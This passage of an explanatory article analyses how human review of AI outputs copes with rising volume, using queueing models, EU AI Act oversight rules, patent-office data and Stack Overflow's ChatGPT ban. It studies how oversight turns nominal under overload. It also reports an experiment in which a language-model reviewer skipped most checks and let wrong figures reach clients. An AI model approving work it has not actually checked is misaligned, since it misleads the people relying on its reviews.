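# Scaling human review of AI outputs: review queues, reviewer capacity and community verification

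## What reviewing AI answers involves

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a report, a piece of code or a recommendation, and decides whether to accept it. Regulators, companies and online communities rely on these checks to catch errors. But the checks take skilled people's time, and AI systems can produce material much faster than people can read it. Scaling human review is the problem of organising the checks, or replacing some of them, when there is more output than the available people can review.

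Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site where programmers write, rate and edit each other's answers. In December 2022, within a week of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, its moderators banned answers written with the chatbot. Their announcement, quoted in Willison (2022), said that the answers were often wrong but typically looked as if they might be good, and that many people were posting them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. People had posted thousands of these answers, and showing that one was bad often took a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject. The moderators wrote that the volume had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

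According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, users faced sanctions for posting ChatGPT answers even where the posts would normally have been acceptable. The rule was based on an answer's origin rather than its quality, presumably because the volunteers could no longer keep up with judging quality. The ban was meant to be temporary, but according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, it lasted for years. However, Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, later tried out AI answers that community members verify.

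Models have improved so much since 2022 that the first ChatGPT's error rate doesn't tell us how often current models are wrong. But even if only one answer in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer still has to read all of them to find it.

### From draft to repair

Generating an answer takes seconds and almost no human effort. The answer then goes into a *review queue*, the set of AI outputs waiting for a person to check them.

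*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) divides the reviewer's next steps into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement a passage makes, since a factual report, an inference and an opinion each call for a different test. Judgment means applying that test. Response is whatever the institution then has to do, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or revising a treatment plan. The verdict may be approval, correction or rejection. Approval does not always involve the least work, because accepted outputs create follow-up work for people, and a more accurate model gets more of its outputs accepted.

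*Per-item load* is the reviewer time that one output needs. *Review capacity* is the reviewer time available in a period at the depth of checking the job requires, so an hour of skimming doesn't count if the job requires close reading. *Utilisation* is the review time needed divided by the review time available. If 120 answers a week take 15 minutes each, they need 30 hours, so a team with 40 hours available has a utilisation of 0.75. At 1 or above, the backlog grows without limit. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that receive a full review. *Nominal review* is review that is recorded as done but is too shallow to find errors reliably.

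Some errors get past even a careful reviewer and come back later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write the chance that an answer still contains an undetected error after r hours of checking as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of an error with no checking, p∞ is the part that no amount of checking removes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill at verification. Each further minute of reading finds less than the minute before. An escaped error may return to the same team as a complaint, an audit finding or a repair job. The human time an answer really costs is therefore the checking time plus, in the unlucky cases, the repair time.

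An invented example shows the trade-off between checking time and repair time. Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error, checking can never get that share below 5%, κ is 2 per hour, and every escaped error takes five hours to repair. With no checking, repairs average 1.5 hours per answer. Half an hour of checking lowers the share of answers with an error to about 14% and the total time to about 1.2 hours. A full hour lowers the share to about 8%, but the total rises again to about 1.4 hours. A team that counted only its own time would stop at around half an hour and knowingly let through one answer in seven with an error. This calculation leaves out the harm to the person who relied on the answer, which in medicine or law may well matter more than the team's time.

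### Before or after release, paid or unpaid

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. With a gate, nothing takes effect until the person approves it. With a switch, the system runs by default and the person can step in, for instance during a short veto window. When reviewers fall behind, answers are delayed if there is a gate but go out unread if there is only a switch.

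The second problem is worse when review happens after release, because the answer is already in use while it waits. On Stack Overflow, posts appeared at once and volunteers voted them down or deleted them afterwards, so programmers could copy faulty code while a post waited for review. Some review after release doesn't correct individual answers. A weekly audit of logs, for example, can change how the system behaves the following week, but the decisions it examines have already taken effect.

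It also matters whether reviewers are paid or volunteers. An employer can pay for more hours, assign people to the dull items and require a certain depth of review. A site that depends on volunteers has much less control, since they choose what to read and can stop. A contributor to the Python forum thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* said that each Stack Exchange site has its own team of volunteer moderators, who liaise with the company's paid staff. Even with a paid team, hiring more people does not always add capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo count as capacity only the time of the scarcest layer, often the senior reviewers or the few specialists who handle escalations, so a company can hire many juniors without increasing it.

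### What the review is for

People who ask for human review may want any of three things, and a review process that provides one can fail badly at another.

One purpose of reviewing an AI answer may be to correct it before it does harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who fixes errors in an AI-written report on one patient. Coverage matters most for this purpose, because reviewers can correct only the answers they open.

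They may instead want to measure how good the system is. This is close to Gaube and colleagues' systemic oversight, in which a designer watches for a decline in performance over many cases and retrains the system if necessary. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen answers can be enough to measure quality, but it would leave nearly all the wrong answers in a large batch uncorrected.

Or they may want someone to be responsible. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted prescription takes on a duty that software cannot, and patients, courts and insurers then know whom to ask. This differs from Gaube and colleagues' third layer, compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Of the three purposes, this one is the easiest to satisfy on paper, since someone can sign without reading anything. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing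 harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Naito uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person in that position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Much of the confusion about whether review works seems to come from mixing up sign-off on individual outputs with measurement of the system's error rate. A hospital can have a signature on every document and still not know how often its AI system makes errors.

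### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring or credit scoring and AI safety components in regulated products. It would not normally cover a forum answer about programming.

Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly, while staying aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output). They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a given case and to stop the system. The extent of these measures depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the organisation using the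 system must also assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. Baum and Laux likewise hold that an overseer can intervene "without being involved in every individual decision". The wording supports this reading, because Article 14 requires checks of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, the deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

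Naito takes Article 14 to presume that reviewers can scrutinise whatever they approve. This sounds stricter than the other reading, but the two are compatible, because a company may choose to meet the duty by having a person approve every output, and reviewers must then actually scrutinise what they approve. Baum and Laux likewise argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without judgment, is part of the process but does not oversee it.

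Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, comes closer to requiring human review of each decision. It restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. Baum and Laux think well-run oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act may protect people better, since a person who approves decisions without checking them can satisfy the wording of Article 22.

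As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products listed in Annex I. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. They did not change the wording of Article 14. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will generally come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

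### Why checking stayed expensive

Writing a plausible answer used to take time and some knowledge, which kept many bad answers from appearing. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that scientific peer review depended on this unplanned filter. AI has removed most of the effort of writing an answer, but checking one still takes most of the effort it used to.

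AI has removed the filter of effort in many other places. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 kinds of submission that AI has made almost effortless to produce, from patent applications to complaint letters. The list includes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. A tailored letter had been worth reading because it was tedious to write. Applicants who used AI got 51% more callbacks, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead.

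Generation also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of getting a correct solution from a model fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another. Checking shows no comparable trend. According to Ma, a reader verifying a scientific paper has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. The author works out that structure once (or, with AI, perhaps never), and every reader who wants to be sure has to rebuild it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that slow feedback and the scarcity of experts raise the cost of verification, and predicts that firms under pressure to automate will deploy unverified output rather than slow down.

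Ma doubts that having AI do the checking as well would be enough. He relies partly on benchmarks in which automated checkers missed many serious errors in manuscripts, but those results may soon be out of date. His stronger, structural argument is that a better generator lets one person submit many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each of them, and careless or dishonest authors will use whatever gets past it. Even so, running a program on every paper takes few resources if the program is good enough. Naito objects that if a person must answer for an output and approves it because an unverified AI checker did, that person has certified something nobody reviewed. This objection is strongest where review exists to make someone answerable, but an imperfect checker can still help where the aim is just to catch more errors.

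### Outputs a machine can check

Some outputs avoid most of this work because a mechanical test can establish that they are correct. Formal proofs are the clearest case. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, checks every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how many proofs arrive that day. Naito therefore leaves such fields out of his analysis.

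To get this certainty, people first have to put the proof into a form the program accepts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, including the trivial ones that human authors skip, and that mathematicians expected the job to take years for that theorem. A human proof can also rely on centuries of published work, whereas a formal one has to start from the tiny fraction of mathematics that someone has already formalised. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

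In software, a compiler and a set of tests can reject a lot of bad code with little effort, but the errors Bartolucci and Vivo describe, which pass review and fail in use, include code that looked perfectly functional. Most other outputs have no such test. Borrowing from mathematics, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions that readers could check piece by piece. He concedes that outside mathematics such a map can make inspection easier but cannot certify that a claim is true. Someone who knows the subject still has to read a medical recommendation or an answer to a stranger's question.

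## Why individual review fails as volume grows

When people have to check every output, their time limits how many outputs they can review. Naito writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the per-item load and C is the review capacity in that period. When V × L is larger than C, either some outputs go unread or reviewers spend less time on each than the job requires. Dividing V × L by C gives the utilisation, so a team cannot fully review everything once its utilisation passes 1. Beyond that point, the highest coverage it can reach is C divided by V × L.

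The inequality is simple arithmetic, but an institution may not have a definite L and C that anyone could measure. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. An institution could estimate C by comparing reviewers' daily workloads with the errors they missed and finding the workload at which missed errors start to rise, but Naito has not done this for any institution.

In a hypothetical team, five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking AI answers, and each answer takes four minutes. Together they have 1,800 minutes a day, enough for 450 answers. Their utilisation is 0.89 at 400 answers a day and 0.98 at 440. At 500 answers a day, the work takes 2,000 minutes and the backlog grows by 50 answers every day.

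After 20 working days at that volume, 1,000 answers are waiting. If the volume then falls back to 400 a day, the team has time for 50 extra answers a day and needs another 20 days to catch up. If it falls only to 440, catching up takes 100 days.

### Waiting below the limit

A team can have enough hours overall and still keep people waiting. Answers arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others, so work piles up now and then. For the average wait before a review begins, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

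W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

The first factor measures congestion. Here ρ is the utilisation, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is the team's busy time divided by its spare time. A team can clear a backlog only when it has spare time. At 400 answers a day, the team in the example has room for 50 more, and the factor is 400/50, or 8. At 440 it has room for only 10 more, and the factor is 44, so a 10% rise in volume makes the wait five and a half times as long.

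The second factor measures how much review times vary. The term c² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. If every answer takes exactly four minutes, c² is 0 and the factor is one half. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, c² is 1 and the factor is 1, so the wait is twice as long as when review times are constant.

The third factor is the time the team needs for an average item, where m is the average reviewer time per item and C is the rate at which the team supplies that time. Five people working at once supply five minutes of review per minute, so a four-minute answer takes the team 0.8 minutes. With c² set to 1, the formula gives the following waits, in minutes of working time:

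| Answers per day | Utilisation | Congestion factor | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.80 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 440 | 0.98 | 44 | 35 |
| 500 | 1.11 | none | grows without limit |

The model treats the team as a single server that finishes one item before starting the next. Five people working separately would each spend the full four minutes on an answer, but near full utilisation, answers would wait about as long for review to start as they do in the model.

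A bigger simplification is the assumption that answers arrive at random, independently of each other. Real work often comes in bursts, for example before a deadline or after a product release. For that case, Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which replaces the 1 in the second factor with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the wait at 400 answers a day rises from about 6 minutes to 16. A manager who hires just enough people for the average volume will therefore see the queue keep growing, and one who expects bursts needs even more spare capacity.

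### Rare repairs and long queues

The four minutes in the example cover only the first check, not the repair of errors that escape it. Bartolucci and Vivo write the total reviewer time for an AI-drafted task as

T = r + M × R

where r is the checking time, R is the repair time, and M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if none does. Suppose one answer in a hundred comes back and takes an hour to repair. The average answer then needs 4.6 minutes instead of 4. At 400 answers a day that makes 1,840 minutes, so a team that seemed to have a ninth of its time free is in fact overloaded.

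Repairs also lengthen the queue by making the work less predictable, and can do so even when AI has made the average task faster. About three times as many new tasks arrive during a three-hour repair as during a one-hour task, and each waits about three times as long, so the repair causes roughly nine times as much waiting. The average wait therefore depends on the average of the squared task time, which a few very long tasks can raise a great deal.

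Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with a simulation. Doing a task by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation (a squared coefficient of variation, c², of 0.10). Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that needs repair. The AI route averages 0.85 hours per task, nine minutes less than working by hand, but its times vary much more, with a c² of 1.25.

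If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team with AI, even though the team with AI works faster on average. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait is about five hours for the manual team and three for the team with AI. The manual team is now so close to its limit that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the occasional long repair. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

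In general, AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A/C)/(1 − λτ_H/C)

where τ is the average reviewer time per task, λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, and the letters A and H mark the AI and manual routes. The left side measures how much less predictable the AI route is. The right side is the unpredictability that the queue can absorb, and it grows with the time AI saves and with the load on the manual team. In the simulation the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at the lower arrival rate and 3.25 at the higher one.

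If all tasks are alike, the model also implies that waits are shortest when every task goes to the route with the shorter queue, rather than being split between the two. Real tasks differ, and Bartolucci and Vivo accept that using AI for only some tasks makes sense when it suits some better than others.

These numbers come from illustrative parameters, not any organisation's records. The model also assumes that an escaped error takes the same time to repair however long the reviewer spent on the draft. If careful reviewers catch the worst errors first, long repairs become rarer and the problem shrinks. A company could check this by recording the total reviewer time for each task, including any later repair. Because long repairs are rare, it would need to keep records for a long time to get a stable average.

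### When AI relieves an overloaded team

AI may still help a team that cannot keep up by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions for this. The first is that the AI route must take less reviewer time in total than doing the task manually:

r + p(r) × μ_R < τ_H

where p(r) is the chance that an error escapes after r hours of checking and μ_R is the average repair time. How quickly the AI writes the draft makes no difference, since the draft takes almost no human time anyway.

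The other condition is that enough of the work goes through AI. The share has to be larger than

(λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

With the simulation's averages, a 15% saving in reviewer time lets a team handle at most about 18% more tasks. A team that can do one hour of work per hour must send at least 61% of its tasks through AI if it receives 1.1 tasks an hour. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even sending every task through AI is not enough, because the tasks would need 1.02 hours of work per hour.

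Meeting both conditions stops the backlog from growing without limit, but the wait may still be long. A team can also easily appear to meet them by leaving some of the work out of its count. If customers or another department must deal with the errors, the team's records will understate the work that using AI creates.

The comparison fits a company whose staff used to write answers and now check AI drafts, but it fits a forum, journal or patent office less well. There, AI saves time for submitters. Reviewers never wrote the submissions, so they save time only with tools that make checking faster.

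### When the load grows every year

So far the volume has been constant. Naito's main result concerns a load that grows by some percentage every year. If volume grows at the rate g_V and per-item load at the rate g_L, the total load grows at the rate g, where

1 + g = (1 + g_V)(1 + g_L)

Suppose that capacity meanwhile grows linearly, by the same number of hours each year. Load then exceeds capacity after t years, where t solves

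(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Here s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity. If g is positive and the team starts with spare capacity, a solution exists because compound growth eventually overtakes any straight line.

If capacity does not grow, a team reaches its limit after ln s / ln(1 + g) years. The five reviewers can clear 450 answers a day, so if they start with 225, the ratio of capacity to load, s, is 2. With load growing 30% a year, they reach their limit after 2.6 years. At this growth rate, doubling any team's capacity delays the limit by 2.6 years. The next doubling costs twice as much and adds only another 2.6 years. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in load, equivalent to 20 times the capacity, would delay the limit by only 11.4 years.

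Steady hiring delays the point at which reviewers fall behind but does not prevent it. If the team of five adds one reviewer a year, it keeps up for about five and a half years, by which time it has ten reviewers. If it adds two a year, it keeps up for a little over eight years and grows to about 21.

Slowing the growth of the load works better. If the load grew 15% a year instead of 30%, the original five reviewers could keep up for five years rather than 2.6. Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters the queue.

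The result fails if capacity compounds too, at least as fast as the load. If capacity grows at a yearly rate h, load overtakes it after

ln s / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h))

years when g is larger than h, and never when it is not. With load growing at 30% and capacity at 20%, the team in the example would last 8.7 years. To keep up indefinitely by hiring alone, it would have to grow by 30% every year, from five reviewers to 69 in a decade.

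The result also stops mattering if growth ends early enough. A site whose volume quadruples and then levels off needs only four times its old capacity. The proof is sound, but it is of little use to an institution that does not know how long its growth will last.

Naito limits the argument to institutions where errors can cause serious harm, no mechanical check is possible, and a human reviewer or the deploying organisation must answer for errors. These institutions also accept submissions from anyone, so the volume isn't tied to the number of reviewers. A hospital whose own doctors use AI for diagnosis falls outside this group because it controls its caseload and may be able to keep up by improving supervision.

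Naito ran 100,000 simulations of an institution that relies only on hiring, training and better tools. Utilisation started between 10% and 50%, volume grew by 10% to 27% a year, per-item load grew by 10% to 40% a year, and capacity rose each year by 10% to 20% of its initial level. Half of the simulated institutions were overloaded within about five years. When volume grew by 50% to 100% a year, half were overloaded within two years. These results depend on the assumed ranges, and there is no direct evidence that per-item load is growing. Even with per-item load held constant, 94.5% of the institutions exceeded their capacity within 30 years.

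### Growth in submissions and reviewers

Applicants filed 82,188 patent applications in Japan in December 2025, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). That was up from 30,507 in November and 169% more than a year earlier. Naito cites a trade-press report that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

However, this was a burst rather than steady compound growth. Applications rose by 16.8% over 2025, and almost all of the rise came in December. From January to November, applicants filed about 276,000 applications, almost exactly as many as in the same months of 2024.

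The surge had not reached the examiners by the end of 2025 either. The Japan Patent Office (JPO) examines an application only if someone requests it, which can happen up to three years after filing. JPO figures show that it received 19,914 requests for examination in December, just 6.2% more than a year earlier, and that requests fell by 0.8% over the whole year. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report For 2026* adds that the time to an examiner's first response did not change much.

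So V in the formula should be the number of examination requests, which was flat in 2025. The extra applications may still turn into requests by late 2028. But a request costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, according to the fee schedule Naito cites, and people who filed in bulk because drafting had become cheap may decide many of their applications are not worth the fee.

Growth rates differ widely between countries. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) cites figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks. Patent applications worldwide rose by 6% in 2025, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, while those from India rose by 37.5%. At 6% a year, doubled capacity would keep up with applications for about 12 years rather than 2.6, long enough to train many examiners.

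Davis (2026) reports in *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* that US patent applications fell by 9% to their lowest level since 2019. The count comes from IFI Claims, a patent-data firm, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). If the firm counts applications when they are published, usually about 18 months after filing, the fall mostly reflects filings from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the latest AI tools.

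The evidence of rapid growth is stronger in science. Naito cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In the study, authors who started using language models then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. This increase happens once per author, but Naito estimates that if adoption spreads over a few years, total volume might grow by 10% to 27% a year during that time.

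Some fields are already growing faster. Authors submitted 33.5% more mathematics papers to arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science, between January and August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. arXiv screens papers but does not referee them, so its moderators' workload grows immediately, while journals' workload grows only when authors send them the same papers.

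The imbalance between journal papers and possible reviewers began before generative AI. Naito cites Hanson and colleagues, who found that the number of indexed articles had been growing faster than the number of active researchers. Since researchers referee each other's papers, this supports the premise that reviewing capacity lags behind the number of papers to review. The count of indexed articles probably understates the reviewing work, because referees also read papers that journals reject.

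Reviewer capacity can grow faster than volume, as it did at the AI conference AAAI 2026. Submissions roughly doubled from the year before, while the programme committee, which reviews the papers, tripled in size. If each paper needed the same number of reviews as before, the average committee member had about a third less to do.

Conferences have an unusual advantage in finding reviewers, because the people who submit papers are often qualified to review them. The pool of reviewers can therefore grow with submissions, and organisers can make reviewing a condition of submitting, whereas a patent office can't ask applicants to examine each other's inventions. But tripling a committee is hard to repeat year after year, and the committee's size doesn't show how many newcomers could review at the required depth. If an experienced chair must also weigh the reviews of each paper, the number of chairs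 may limit how many papers a conference can handle.

### Hiring more reviewers

Naito's corollary for compound capacity shows that hiring more reviewers is not enough if the load grows faster than capacity over the long run. The argument therefore does not need Naito's claim that hiring raises capacity linearly at best. That claim is too strong in general, since AAAI's committee grew much faster than that in one year.

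Hiring can also be enough when growth is modest. In South Korea, the average wait for a patent examination fell from 16.1 months in 2024 to 14.7 months in 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *[기고] 소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, a trade-press column about mass patent filing by the Japanese company SoftBank. The government was recruiting more examiners in 2026, mainly in fields such as AI and computing. But the column warns that tens of thousands of simultaneous applications in one field would strain its examiners, and a national average can hide such an overload.

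Whether an institution can keep hiring reviewers depends largely on who pays for them. Four minutes of review at $30 an hour costs $2. If each AI output is worth much more than that to someone who will pay for the check, review can grow with volume. This may well work for a law firm that bills clients for checked contracts, or a patent office whose fees cover its examiners' time. It probably won't work for a free website that publishes AI answers. Generating an answer may cost the site a few cents or less, so paying $2 to check each one would remove most of the reason for using AI. Sites that rely on volunteers don't have the option of paying for more review, and extra answers don't by themselves bring in more volunteers.

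Hiring also takes time. A burst like Japan's in December can arrive within a month, while a new examiner needs much longer to learn the job. An institution can keep extra reviewers for such bursts, but it then pays for reviewers who have little to do in ordinary months.

### Better models

Another objection is that better AI models make fewer errors, so their outputs should need less checking. This is a strong objection, given how fast AI models have improved. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a lower error rate directly reduces repair work and also makes it reasonable to spend less time on each check.

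Naito argues that better accuracy can speed up judgment, but not triage or response. Rare errors are also harder for people to spot than common ones. And if better tools lead people to submit more, total errors may rise. In Naito's example, applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

The arithmetic is correct, but it includes only the harm. The agency in the example also approves far more useful products than before, and some of the new applications may replace worse ones. Naito answers that where errors do serious damage, society tolerates only a certain absolute number of errors. That seems right for a drug with fatal side effects but less convincing for a programming answer that fails to run.

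The effect on reviewers depends on whether the checking time falls once or keeps falling. Suppose a better model lets the five reviewers check an answer in one minute instead of four. Their capacity quadruples to 1,800 answers a day, which is enough to absorb 5.3 years of 30% annual growth. If the checking time falls further every year, g_L is negative and the total load may not grow at all. Naito's simulations cover only constant or growing per-item load, which is a serious omission when models are improving so quickly.

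Still, the time spent checking each answer can't keep falling for long if a person has to read every one. To offset 30% annual growth in volume, it would have to fall by 23% a year. Starting from four minutes, reviewers would have about 17 seconds per answer after ten years, which is too little to read most answers, let alone check them. Even if a near-perfect model justified so little attention per answer, it would be more sensible to read a few answers properly and leave the rest unread.

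## How overload changes the quality of review

When an overloaded team must record a decision on every answer, it cannot openly skip any, so it spends less time on each. The queue stays short and every answer has a reviewer's name beside it, so coverage looks complete even though much of the review is in name only.

A stable queue doesn't prove that a team has enough capacity. In the waiting-time formula, the time spent on each item doesn't depend on workload, so too much work always produces a backlog. But real reviewers can keep up with almost any volume by spending less time on each item, and overload then leads to missed errors instead of longer waits.

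### More missed errors without a backlog

Naito distinguishes the errors reviewers find from the errors they miss. If V answers arrive, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, then reviewers find Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). An institution responds to the errors it finds, but when reviewers hurry, d falls and reviewers miss most of the additional errors.

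Bartolucci and Vivo's curve relating checking time to undetected errors gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the hypothetical team of five again, with 1,800 minutes of review a day. Suppose that 10% of answers contain an error, that no amount of checking gets this below 1%, and that four minutes of checking removes 80% of the errors that checking can remove. If the reviewers always clear the queue and give every answer equal time, the curve predicts the following:

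| Answers per day | Minutes per answer | Errors found per day | Errors missed per day | Share of answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 4 | 32 | 13 | 7.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 54 | 126 | 3.0% |

Volume quadruples and missed errors rise tenfold, but the team never has a backlog. Reviewers also correct a smaller share of the answers, so the AI appears more accurate in the team's records.

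Bartolucci and Vivo assumed the shape of this curve rather than fitting it to data on real reviewers. The curve also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to open an answer and understand the question, so very short checks may find even fewer errors than the table suggests.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Few reviewers would give every draft equal time. An experienced reviewer can often spot a risky draft at a glance, for example by its vague citations or a missing calculation. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how such a reviewer should divide the time to keep total costs as low as possible.

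Suppose the reviewer thinks a draft has a probability π of containing an error. An escaped error costs K, and an hour of checking costs θ because other tasks have to wait. Checking for r hours lowers the chance of an escaped error to πe^(−κr), if for simplicity enough checking would remove every error. The expected cost of the draft is then

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour. It is worth starting only if this exceeds θ, so the reviewer passes without checking every draft whose risk is below

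π* = θ/(κK)

With a riskier draft, the reviewer goes on until another minute would cost more than it saves. That point comes after

r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

hours, when the remaining risk has fallen to π*. A longer queue raises θ, since each hour of checking now delays more tasks. The threshold π* goes up, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts. The logarithm gets smaller as well, so each of those drafts gets less time.

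The cost θ of an hour of checking depends on how long reviewers spend on each draft, because longer checks lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the checking times it produces. In one of their examples, tasks arrive at the same rate but more of them are risky. As a result, θ triples and the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of an error to 33%. By their formula, checking falls from 31 minutes to none for a draft with a 30% chance of an error, and from 46 minutes to 13 for a draft with a 50% chance. The team's utilisation is still 0.62, so checking can decline long before a team reaches its limit.

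The model assumes that reviewers are neither lazy nor biased, and that they weigh the costs as their organisation would. If a missed error harms a customer and the reviewer never hears of it, the reviewer will act on too low a value of K and check even less.

Reviewers also need to know roughly how often the AI is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. It also corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so it let errors through because it didn't check, not because it couldn't recognise them. However, the model was following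 costs written into its prompt, not getting tired as a person would, so the result is closer to a demonstration of the theory than to evidence about people.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best field evidence on human reviewers comes from the US Patent Office, which sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on each application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts this allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of AI patents had 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the least complex fields, the allowance fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2 over the same grades.

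Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used records of 1.4 million applications that had received a final decision by July 2012. They controlled for years of experience and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so lasting differences between examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners did not simply get easier ones.

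As the hours fell by about half, grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and became less likely to reject an application as obvious. Obviousness rejections take a lot of time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The patents they granted after these promotions seem to have been worse on average, since owners renewed them less often and other patents cited them less. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if all examiners had as much time as those at GS-7.

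Promotion to the highest grades also lets examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which might make them more lenient even if their review time stayed the same. But earlier promotions cut review time without changing this supervision, and Frakes and Wasserman used that difference to help isolate the effect of time.

This is strong evidence that professionals doing real work become less thorough when they have less time per item. It doesn't show how they would react to a sudden surge, since the office fixed the hours in advance. It also doesn't measure missed errors directly, because nobody established which of the extra patents were invalid.

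Naito concludes from the study that review becomes more lenient when time is short. But that may depend on which decision is the default. US examiners must grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. If reviewers instead had to justify every approval, they might reject too many when short of time. Most AI outputs take more work to correct than to approve with a click, so leniency seems more likely.

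### People working with stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial run from Yale University with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

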